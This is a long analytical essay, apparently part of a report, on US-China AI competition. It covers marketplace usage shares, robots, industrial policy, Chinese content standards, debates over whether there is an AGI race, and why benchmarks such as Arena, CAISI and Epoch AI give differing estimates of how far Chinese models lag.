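In the week to 22 November, six of the nine most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, and they handled 111 trillion of the marketplace's 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Chinese models lower in the ranking would add to that share. OhmyNews gives higher figures for the third week of November, 89% for Chinese models and 53.5% for DeepSeek, but these appear to be shares of the ten leading models' tokens. If so, DeepSeek probably handled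 about a third of all tokens, and the marketplace was less concentrated than 53.5% implies. In a later record week, DeepSeek's leading model alone handled 100 trillion tokens, and about two thirds of all traffic went to Chinese models, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*.

OpenRouter is small, and its price-conscious developers are a poor guide to companies with long contracts. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimated its annualised revenue at $140 million in July 2026. OpenAI's revenue reached $12 billion in 2025, according to Guo and Xu. This comparison understates OpenRouter's size, because OpenRouter keeps only a fee from what developers spend. Ngai and Leung claim that Chinese open models account for a third of language model use worldwide, but they don't say where this was measured. OpenRouter's data couldn't support the claim,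 given UK Investor Magazine's estimate that such marketplaces carry less than a tenth of the world's tokens.

Low prices explain much of the growth. In October, DeepSeek charged as little as 15 cents for a million input tokens, the text a customer sends to the model, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4, according to Dong-A Ilbo. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, other companies can also sell access to its models, and much of the money customers spend on a Chinese model can go to them. DonanımHaber reports that more than 40 providers offer DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter, and that competition among them and discounts for text the model has already processed have cut the average input price to about one cent per million tokens.

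A model with a lower price per token may not be cheaper per task, since it may need several times as many tokens as another model to do the same work. Price differences also mean that a model can lead in use and trail in revenue. In the October week, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash ranked first with 41 trillion tokens and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked eighth with 5 trillion. If every token had been billed at the input price in Dong-A Ilbo's comparison, V4.1 Flash would have brought in about $6 million and Opus 5.5 about $20 million. Actual bills differ because of discounts and the higher price of output.

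JPMorgan's analysts think that China is gaining ground in areas where a lead is hard to reverse. OpenRouter data is weak evidence for this, because developers who moved to Chinese models within eight months could leave just as fast if a cheaper American model appeared. But DeepSeek's traffic still grew after it raised its prices considerably in mid-August, so low prices are not the only thing keeping its customers.

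### Robots in factories

China's lead in manufacturing is easier to establish. It had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024, compared with 393,700 in the United States, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, a commentary from the American think tank CSIS. China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide that year, up from 51.1% in 2023, according to *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, China Innovation Watch's summary of Stanford University's AI Index.

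These counts include all industrial robots, whether or not they use AI. A traditional welding arm, for example, only repeats a movement that an engineer has programmed. China also has many more factory workers than the United States, so its lead is smaller per worker than in total. Still, the robots mean that many Chinese factories have the equipment and staff to use AI in machines if it becomes reliable enough.

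Humanoid robots depend more directly on AI, and Chinese companies make them cheaply. Unitree sells one from $4,900, and AgiBot has built about 10,000 units. AgiBot's production figure doesn't show how many of its robots do useful work without help. About 100 of its humanoids work for up to 17 hours a day, but people control them remotely. The American company Figure AI tested its Figure 02 for 11 months on a BMW production line, where the robot loaded more than 90,000 parts. Investors expect more from the sector, since robotics received 38.2% of Chinese venture capital for AI in 2025, according to China Innovation Watch.

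### AI Plus and measured adoption

The Chinese government's AI Plus programme aims to spread AI through industry, services, health care and government, according to DW. The State Council, China's cabinet, published the plan in August 2025. The plan's targets are for smart devices, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) and similar applications to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

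These are targets, so they don't show how widely AI has been adopted. They would also be hard to check. If new phones with AI features count as smart devices, China could come close to 70% as people replace their old phones, without any change in how factories or hospitals work.

CSIS compares three surveys of actual AI adoption: one by the software company SAS and the research firm Coleman Parkes, one by the consultancy McKinsey, and one by Microsoft.

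| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

China is ahead in the first survey, level in the second and behind in the third. An organisation counts as a user even if only one department has tried a chatbot, which helps explain why the figures for organisations are so much higher than those for people. The first survey also found that slightly more American than Chinese organisations had fully implemented AI, a measure closer to what Ding means by diffusion.

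The Microsoft percentages can support either side. They imply about 150 million AI users in China and 58 million in the United States. These totals matter for studying market size or the amount of data users produce. The share of people using AI matters more for economic growth, and the United States leads on that measure. CSIS concludes that it is unclear whether China has an advantage in diffusion.

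Fast adoption could also harm the government that promotes it. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer argues that spreading AI throughout society could bring large economic growth and social unrest at the same time.

### Chinese standards in other countries

Some analysts, including Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, expect Chinese models to carry Chinese rules abroad. Under the Chinese standard TC260-003, developers must sample 4,000 items from each collection of training data, and they may not use the source if more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and negative" information, which includes politically unwelcome material. DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989. Wong and Fedasiuk say that removing a model's basic filters does not undo the rules' influence,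 because the model's weights still reflect the data that the rules allowed.

They describe three ways such rules could spread. Chinese officials and companies are active in international standards bodies, to which China submitted 505 proposals in 2025. China also makes agreements with groups of countries, such as one in September 2025 with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to launch an AI safety network and work on a joint action plan modelled on AI Plus. Finally, Chinese companies sell data centres and telecom networks. Since 2017 they have invested or won contracts worth more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure across 106 countries. A government that already has Huawei equipment and Chinese advisers may find it convenient to copy Chinese rules too. American companies would then have to censor their models, build a separate version or stay out of that market.

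The proposals, agreements and contracts are facts, but the spread of Chinese content rules is a prediction. Wong and Fedasiuk mention joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia but don't say what those standards require, and they name no country that has adopted TC260-003 or an equivalent. They accept that China's diplomacy may have been more show than substance. JPMorganChase states as fact that Chinese models and infrastructure shape other countries' standards and data rules, but the estimate that follows is about downloads, which it says reached equal numbers for Chinese and American models in 2025. Dunivin's study comes closest to a measurement, but it covers researchers' use of models rather than their governments' laws.

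The prediction also combines several kinds of influence. A model's refusals affect people who ask it about Tiananmen, a technical standard affects how engineers connect systems, and a law affects what a company may publish. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, but that does not subject the company to Chinese content rules. The investor and developer Kai-Fu Lee tells Ngai and Leung that users of open-weight models can remove or add whatever they want. That is easier for a company with skilled engineers than for a small ministry that installs the model unchanged, so content controls are most likely to spread to places with little technical expertise. A researcher could test this by asking deployed systems in several countries the same political questions and comparing each country's AI rules before and after it bought Chinese infrastructure.

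### Weak demand and low revenue

Guo and Xu reject the argument from use almost entirely. They say that industrial revolutions need strong demand as well as inventions. High American wages give companies a reason to automate, while China suffers from weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices. They also argue that no industrial revolution has begun outside advanced democratic capitalism. In their view, the Communist Party controls courts, banks and private companies, so the state can produce an isolated success like DeepSeek but not the long series of innovations that an industrial revolution requires.

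The historical claim is a poor guide to what can happen now, because there have been only a few industrial revolutions and most British adults could not vote during the first one. Chinese factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 despite deflation and lower pay, which counts against the claim about wages. Subsidies may explain some of those purchases, and a factory can automate and still lose money. According to CSIS, total profits in China's electric vehicle industry fell by 33% between 2017 and 2024 as companies competed for local government support. China's manufacturers have automated despite weak demand, though weak demand may still keep the country from becoming rich through AI.

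The objection about software revenue is better supported, and even writers who take China's approach seriously accept much of it. Ngai and Leung estimate that China's software market is about a quarter the size of the $237 billion American market. Chinese companies often build their own tools instead of paying for them, and state-owned enterprises value large workforces and resist automation. Jun Xu, an investor they interview, points out that what businesses will pay for AI depends on the cost of the office workers it helps or replaces, and Chinese salaries are much lower. According to ThePrint, consumers don't make up for the lower business spending, because China's market consists mostly of free services that are increasingly hard to make money from. Guo and Xu report that leading Chinese chatbots each had between 10 and 150 million monthly users, mostly in China, when ChatGPT had over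 800 million weekly users.

Low revenue doesn't undermine China's present role as a supplier of AI, because a laboratory in Berlin can use a free model whether or not its maker earns anything. But developers need profits to build their next models, unless investors or the state pay for them. JPMorganChase notes that poor returns are one reason some Chinese developers now restrict access to their weights. Alibaba did so with Qwen4-Max. If others follow, foreign users could keep the models they already have but would have to buy access to newer ones.

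An analyst can include China in an analysis of AI power without expecting it to lead an industrial revolution, which Guo and Xu conclude it can't do. China already has most of the world's new factory robots, about half or more of the traffic on OpenRouter and the most downloaded family of open-weight models.

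## The case that China is invoked too much and examined too little

China comes up often in American debates about AI, including those over regulation. Some people who study the country complain that audiences learn very little from this, because speakers who cite China seldom check what its companies and officials are doing.

### The "but China" bundle

Qian, who criticizes waiting for a safe lead over China, studies Chinese AI at GovAI, an AI governance research institute. She noticed that people kept saying China was catching up or even winning, even though Chinese models stayed behind American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. She attributes this to six beliefs, which she calls the "but China" bundle. Three are about AI's inputs (talent, electricity and data), and the others are about its results (commercial success, the use of open-weight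 models, and diffusion).

The beliefs about inputs suggest that China will speed up, because it has engineers, power stations and data in reserve. The beliefs about outcomes suggest that the frontier is America's only advantage, so a slowdown would give that up while China stayed ahead in everything else. Both sets of beliefs make regulation look too risky. Together they are also hard to argue with, because someone who concedes the point about benchmarks can move on to electricity and then to factories.

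For each input, Qian asks whether the claim is true and whether it would matter during a slowdown. Qian disputes, for example, the common belief that surveillance and closed Chinese apps give China more data to train on. Raw data, Qian argues, is mainly useful for pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Chinese and American developers mostly use the same Western internet for this. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers. Tencent, which owns WeChat, may have an advantage there, but Chinese companies have little reason to share data with one another.

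Pre-training also matters less than it did, because more of the improvement now comes from post-training, in which developers train a model further on specialised tasks and feedback. Qian cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Chinese developers still buy much of the specialised data they need for post-training, and years of camera footage can't replace that data for tasks such as repairing software.

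Qian traces many of the bundle's claims to three errors. People mistake ambitions for achievements when they cite a government plan, such as AI Plus, as if officials had already carried it out. They mistake resources for usable capability when they point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, although it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into AI. They also generalize from a few examples. Some famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

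The same errors can make China look weaker than it is. DeepSeek's limits on free use in November 2026, for example, don't prove that Chinese developers in general had run out of chips.

Larger samples help avoid the third error. For an earlier article, *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 records from the Chinese register in which companies must file public-facing generative models before launch. She found disorderly competition rather than the centrally planned race that many foreigners imagine. A register of public products wouldn't reveal a secret government project, but it covers far more of the industry than the few companies most foreigners can name.

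Qian addresses a narrower question than AI power as a whole. When she says an input matters little, she means it wouldn't let China take the lead at the frontier while the United States slowed down. Factory robots may be irrelevant to that and still affect which country makes the world's goods. Her argument removes some bad reasons for refusing to regulate, but analysts can't use it to estimate how much power China gains by using AI or supplying it to others.

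She also calls the problem more psychological than technical. Psychology may explain why people believe weak evidence, but an anxious official can still be right that a lead of a few months is too short. How long the lead should be depends partly on what one expects the Chinese government to do with a stronger model, which benchmarks don't measure.

### Whether there is a race

Qian's argument is compatible with a race that China is losing, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, questions whether the two countries are in the same race at all. The supposed race is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Many in Washington believe the first country to reach it will gain lasting dominance. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh objects that a race needs at least two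 competitors who are trying to win. He says the stronger versions of the story of a race come almost entirely from the West, and that the actual race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States. The Wire China likewise calls the story of a US-China race to AGI powerful but misleading.

This concern is older than ChatGPT. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines, cites a 2018 warning by Ó hÉigeartaigh and a colleague that talk of a race carries risks in addition to those of an actual race. Developers who believe a rival is about to overtake them may drop precautions, even if they are mistaken.

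Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, gives more examples of American companies using the idea. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead. In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for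 training data.

Democrats as well as Republicans talk about winning against China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues that domestic regulation has been sacrificed to arms-race thinking, cites the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell, who spoke this way at a hearing in May 2025.

The race with China can also justify opposite policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for tighter export controls by citing the danger of China getting powerful AI first, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Because the race can be used to argue both for and against selling chips to China, invoking it does little to settle what the government should do.

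Whether the race is real, however, depends on Chinese intentions rather than American motives. Transformer notes that the AI Plus plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, the kind of technology Ding's theory covers. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, a step Transformer considers necessary for any serious state AGI project.

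The evidence about compute is the strongest, because a government can easily leave a word out of a published plan but would struggle to hide a national project that took scarce chips away from Alibaba and Tencent. Transformer's comparison of investment is weaker, because its figures were out of date within months. In spring 2026, the article compared the roughly $2 billion Zhipu had raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. Zhipu's September financing alone was more than twice that $2 billion.

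Other evidence suggests that Beijing also sees AI as a source of national strength. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes China's 2017 AI plan, which calls for integrating AI with national defence and increasing "comprehensive national power". *The three main doctrines* cites the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment, and a report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. None of this proves that China wants to reach AGI first, since a government that only wanted AI in every factory might also spend heavily and protect its experts. But Chinese writers do talk of a race, including one translated in Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*, who calls it a contest between the national powers behind the companies.

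Intentions can also change in response to what the other side does. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judge that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, but that the United States could provoke it into doing so. They warn that a race could end with the United States overtaken, a war, or humans losing control of AI altogether. A year earlier, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), two of them argued that the rhetoric had shifted towards a race but that no race to AGI was yet under way.

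There are signs that American talk of a contest with China is hardening attitudes among Chinese researchers. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that in September 2026, Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek wrote on his blog that he had no choice but to join the "cruel arms race" among AI companies. He especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Most Chinese commenters agreed with him. Still, reading Beijing's plans into one engineer's blog would again mistake an example for the whole.

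At a conference in Washington in April 2026, a moderator asked whether "rivalry" was the right word for US-China relations in technology. *The China Debate We're Not Having* (Kuo, 2026) reports that one panellist said yes, because both sides believe they are rivals. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America answered that rivalry serves specific actors and interests. Both answers can be true. If the two governments come to act on the belief that they are rivals, analysts will have to study the race whatever its origins.

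### A world of two players

An analyst who avoids these errors can still misdescribe the world by adding China to an American list and doing no further analysis. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews policy documents and 62 publications that used the phrase "AI cold war", and traces the phrase to a *Wired* article of October 2018. Defenders of the phrase argue that AI has military as well as civilian uses, is hard to contain within borders and attracts heavy investment from armed forces. Critics reply that the phrase exaggerates China's abilities, serves the interests of technology and defence companies, and makes cooperation on research and regulation harder.

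Some of the critics' evidence is out of date because the review stops at 2024. For example, one author they cite counted 61 notable American models and only 15 Chinese ones. Another objection, from He and Heeks, doesn't depend on how strong China is. They argue that researchers who tell a story with two sides treat every other country as territory to win, and so overlook what those countries want and do.

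In *Pragmatic pluralism* (2025), Turobov, Coyle and Harding of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy looked for what such a story leaves out. They collected 327 official documents on AI from 2015 to 2024: 72 from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), 85 from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20 group of major economies. They used a language model for a first round of coding by theme, then checked the quotations by hand, developed the themes and mapped the connections between them.

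All four organisations prioritised the same ten themes, including education and skills, work, gender equality and climate policy, but they often chose different means. To reduce bias in AI systems, APEC favours regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision, while the African Union promises datasets that represent African cultures. Turobov and colleagues call this functional equivalence, meaning that different rules can serve the same purpose. They conclude that governments can cooperate without adopting a single model, whether American, Chinese or European.

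The study shows that these organisations discuss similar problems, but the equivalence is less certain. Themes such as "digital economy" and "international cooperation" are so broad that governments with opposite policies could share them. A sandbox and a better dataset might both reduce bias, but declarations and strategies can't show whether either has done so. The argument also depends on the organisations being more separate from the two great powers than they are. The United States and China both belong to APEC and the G20, which produced 143 of the 327 documents. The study attributes 62% of world output to a "global majority" that rejects the binary choice, but that figure is APEC's share, which includes both countries.

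ASEAN is a better example. In 2024 it issued a joint statement on AI with the United States, dealt with China over its governance initiative and agreed with India to work on digital technology. Turobov (2026) uses these cases in *Beyond the AI arms race* to argue that an organisation can gain influence by bringing others into talks it hosts. Wong and Fedasiuk cite ASEAN's 2025 agreement with China on an AI safety network as a way for Chinese rules to spread. Alongside ASEAN's dealings with the United States and India, the agreement looks more like an attempt to avoid depending on anyone.

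Turobov also criticises the more careful comparison in which America leads in developing AI and China in deploying it. In his view, this measures the contest better but still assumes that only two countries are competing. The same criticism applies to much of the case for China as a second centre of AI power, which rests on comparing American and Chinese totals.

Influence over rules has limits if a country has to buy everything it regulates. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) gives a bleaker account of countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have suffered economic and racial marginalisation. It describes them as dependent on American and Chinese companies that set standards for everyone else, and names Baidu alongside Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In Africa, 37% of people use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide.

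African governments also write their own AI rules. The African Union's July 2024 strategy groups risks by what they threaten, including the environment and African values, while the EU's AI Act groups them by severity. By July 2025, 13 African countries had an AI strategy or a draft policy. A study of AI rules in Nigeria that covered every large American and Chinese developer would still miss the bills before Nigeria's parliament.

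China doesn't fit neatly into a division between the West and everyone else. Okolo and Raji have to treat it as an exception to their account of Western concentration, since it holds 69.7% of AI patents. Grouping China with poorer countries because it isn't Western hides those countries' dependence on Chinese suppliers.

In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Stanford researcher Graham Webster defines a lead as a set of tasks that a particular user can do with one country's models but not the other's. The US has a lead wherever only an American model is good enough, and China has one wherever a user needs high performance and also has to run the model on its own machines without the developer's permission. By this definition, the leading country could be different for a hospital in Nairobi than for a bank in New York.

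### Counting China and fearing it

If Americans exaggerate China's progress, analysts need to replace the exaggerated estimates with better ones rather than automatically give China less weight. The better estimates may be lower for one part of AI power and higher for another. For example, someone who expects China to have the world's best model next month probably overestimates its position in building AI, but may not know how many scientists outside China use Chinese open-weight models.

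Counting China means giving its companies, users and rules the weight that the evidence supports on a particular question. People can do this without fearing China, that is, without treating it as a threat that justifies some action. They can also fear China without counting it. For example, a senator who says that America must beat China has expressed a fear without weighing China's companies, users or rules.

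Measuring China's AI progress carefully can reduce fear of it. In December 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones and estimated that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. The article concludes that an American slowdown would also hurt Chinese developers, because they gain so much from American progress, and that the United States has more room to regulate on its own than many people think.

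The lag can also increase concern. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts it at about six and a half months, nearly the same as ChinaTalk's estimate. It warns that whatever makes the strongest American model dangerous will probably reach a Chinese model about six months later. A safety plan that covers only American companies would miss this risk. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, took a lead of six to nine months to mean that "every month counts", so America had to hurry. The length of the lag supports these conclusions only when combined with a view about what slows China down and what its models would be used for.

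Some writers think Americans fear China too little. An article in American Affairs, also published on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that Americans are overconfident. It says they assumed Chinese companies could only copy, until DeepSeek surprised them, and that many now assume Chinese models will always be cheaper and worse. The article points out that China became America's equal in other industries by selling good-enough products at very low prices, and argues that Americans judge the AI race by criteria of their own choosing.

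Leading figures in Chinese AI were less confident in January 2026, at least about the frontier. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Zhipu's Tang Jie warned that the gap might be widening, though Tencent's Yao Shunyu thought China could catch up in three to five years. These executives may have had reasons to sound modest, such as winning state support for chipmaking. But even if their forecasts about the frontier are accurate, they wouldn't refute the article, because a company can win on price without having the best product.

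Qian and the American Affairs article disagree about which measure to use. Qian thinks people turn to factories and downloads because the frontier gives them too little to worry about, while the article objects that people look at the frontier and feel safe. Qian's measure, the frontier, is better for deciding whether to slow frontier development. The article's measure suits a study of who will supply ordinary businesses in ten years. However, the article's comparison with earlier industries is incomplete, because a manufacturer that drives out its competitors can raise its prices later, but customers can keep using the open-weight models they already have.

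## How far Chinese models are behind, and why the measures disagree

In the spring of 2026, two institutions gave very different estimates of how far China was behind, largely because they measured different things. Stanford University's AI Index put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one. Caixin took this to mean that the gap had largely closed (*U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind.

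### Scores and months

Researchers can measure the gap as the difference in score between today's best American and best Chinese models on the same test. They can also measure it in time, as the capability lag, which is how long ago an American model reached the best Chinese model's current score.

The gap in scores and the lag in time can move in opposite directions. Suppose the best American score rises by one point a month and Chinese developers reach each level six months later. They are then six points behind. If American progress speeds up to two points a month and Chinese developers cut their delay to four months, a chart of scores would show them eight points behind, even though they are following faster than before.

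### What 2.7% means on Arena

Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. According to Fudan University's summary of the index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 2.7% ahead of the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview in March 2026.

If 2.7% is the difference between ratings of about 1,500, it amounts to roughly 40 points. Under the standard formula for such ratings, 1/(1 + 10^(−40/400)), Claude would be expected to win about 56% of votes against the Chinese model. If Claude's rating were 1,400 instead, the share would be about 55%.

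The percentage gap between two Arena ratings depends on where the rating scale starts, which is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's rating without changing any prediction about votes, but the same 40-point lead would fall from 2.7% to 1.6%. Stanford's 2.7% is therefore not comparable with a percentage from another test.

A 56% share of votes is also weak evidence about hard tasks. Either model can write a decent email, so voters choose by tone or layout, and few voters can check a long proof or a large program. Arena is a better guide to which chatbot ordinary users will like, and the two models were close on that measure. The narrowing of the gap over several years is also real. Fortune (2026) reports that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) follows Arena scores from May 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading American model, and that the gap has nearly closed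 since. A section of the report's technical chapter is headed "Model Performance Converges at the Frontier".

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering hacking, programming, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using an approach based on item response theory, which comes from exam design. The theory gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. When the two scores are equal, the model succeeds half the time.

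On CAISI's scale, as on Arena's, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, and Claude Opus 4.6, the American model in Stanford's comparison, scored 999. Opus 4.6 would therefore solve about 76% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, scored 1,260 and would solve about 93% of them.

The individual results show where the gap comes from.

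| Benchmark | Kind of task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (estimate from a sample) |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Expert science questions | 96% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research science | 79% | 74% |
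| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |

V4 Pro's combined score was 2% lower than GPT-5.5's on the three mathematics tests and 46% lower on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges. A journalist could take either figure from the same report and accurately call it the gap between the two models.

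The best models solve nearly every problem on the mathematics tests. A model that scores 100% can't score any higher, while a weaker one can still catch up. Score gaps on old tests therefore tend to shrink even if the stronger model keeps improving.

Developers choose which results to publish, which also affects the measured gap. On the tests in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The results differed because DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests. DeepSeek need not have invented anything, and CAISI got the same result when it repeated the GPQA-Diamond test.

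CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results. Some of the tests are secret, so developers can't have trained a model on the answers, but outsiders can't check those tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI, as a US government agency, may have a political agenda. It also notes that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap, while Artificial Analysis's index showed a fairly steady one.

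CAISI's next estimate showed a smaller gap, which suggests that CAISI is not simply biased against Chinese models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) found that Z.ai's June model matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Z.ai had claimed more, placing the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

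The change from eight months to six may come partly from a change in tests, so it doesn't prove that China was catching up. The results for GLM-5.2 no longer included ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests. On seven of the eight tests that appear in both reports, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other.

### When to start counting

Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces the index Qian uses, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months, and every model at the frontier was American. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

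For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and finds the last day when the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. It therefore measures the lag from when American developers move past a level, which can be months after they first reach it.

The measured lag depends on the date it is counted from. Epoch AI gives Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, a score of 149.9, practically the same as GPT-5's 150.0. GPT-5 was exactly eight months old that day. Epoch's rule gives a lag of less than five months, however, because no American model was clearly better than GPT-5 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. CAISI's comparison of V4 Pro with GPT-5 counts from GPT-5's release, and this difference alone could explain about three months of disagreement.

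The right starting date depends on the question. Counting from the first American model that had an ability measures how long after the Americans Chinese developers gained it, while Epoch's rule measures how long the Americans have had something better.

Epoch also reported that the best open-weight models had been, on average, four months and eight points behind the best closed ones since January 2026. This is close to a comparison of China with the United States, because the leading open-weight models were mostly Chinese and the leading closed ones American. But applying Epoch's rule for comparing countries to the same scores gives a lag of more than seven months in late March and about five on 20 April, when Moonshot released Kimi K2.6. Epoch probably calculated the four-month average differently.

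The gap in points also depends on when models are released. The table shows Epoch's scores for the leading model on each side after some of the releases that winter and spring.

| Date | New release | Best Chinese score | Best American score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 153.5 | 7.0 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 146.5 | 154.2 | 7.7 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 154.2 | 6.0 |
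| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 148.2 | 156.6 | 8.4 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 148.2 | 157.7 | 9.5 |
| 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 157.7 | 7.8 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 157.7 | 6.1 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 151.6 | 159.4 | 7.8 |

An article written on 5 March could have reported that China was falling behind, and one written on 20 April that it was catching up. On 23 April, an OpenAI release undid about half of that gain. From mid-December to late April, both sides improved by about five points, so the gap barely changed.

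These scores are imprecise. Epoch's error ranges for Kimi K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) and GPT-5.5 Pro (155.8 to 167.5) overlap. American models have led for so long that the overall gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference of one or two points between models is not reliable, and under Epoch's rule it can count as several months of lag.

Unreleased models complicate the count further. OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Counting from the presentation rather than the release adds nearly four months to the time Chinese developers took to match o3, although OpenAI may have improved the model in between. Some systems are left out of the comparison entirely, such as Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician", which Epoch lists as unreleased and without an overall score. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, so comparing public models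 could understate or overstate the real lag.

### Hacking tests

In July 2026, newspapers reported a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that the leading Chinese open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber security tests. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI had the models look for security flaws, analyse encryption and attempt longer attacks on their own. Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in* explains that the tests concerned cyber security, but NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presents the result as a finding about AI in general.

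CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this estimate. The model matched the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking but lagged by six months overall. The lag can vary by field, so the British figure can't replace a general one.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, shows how far user votes and hard tests can diverge. Within hours it became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's coding ranking, which is based on user votes. A week later, the British and American governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model was far below the best American models at attacking software.

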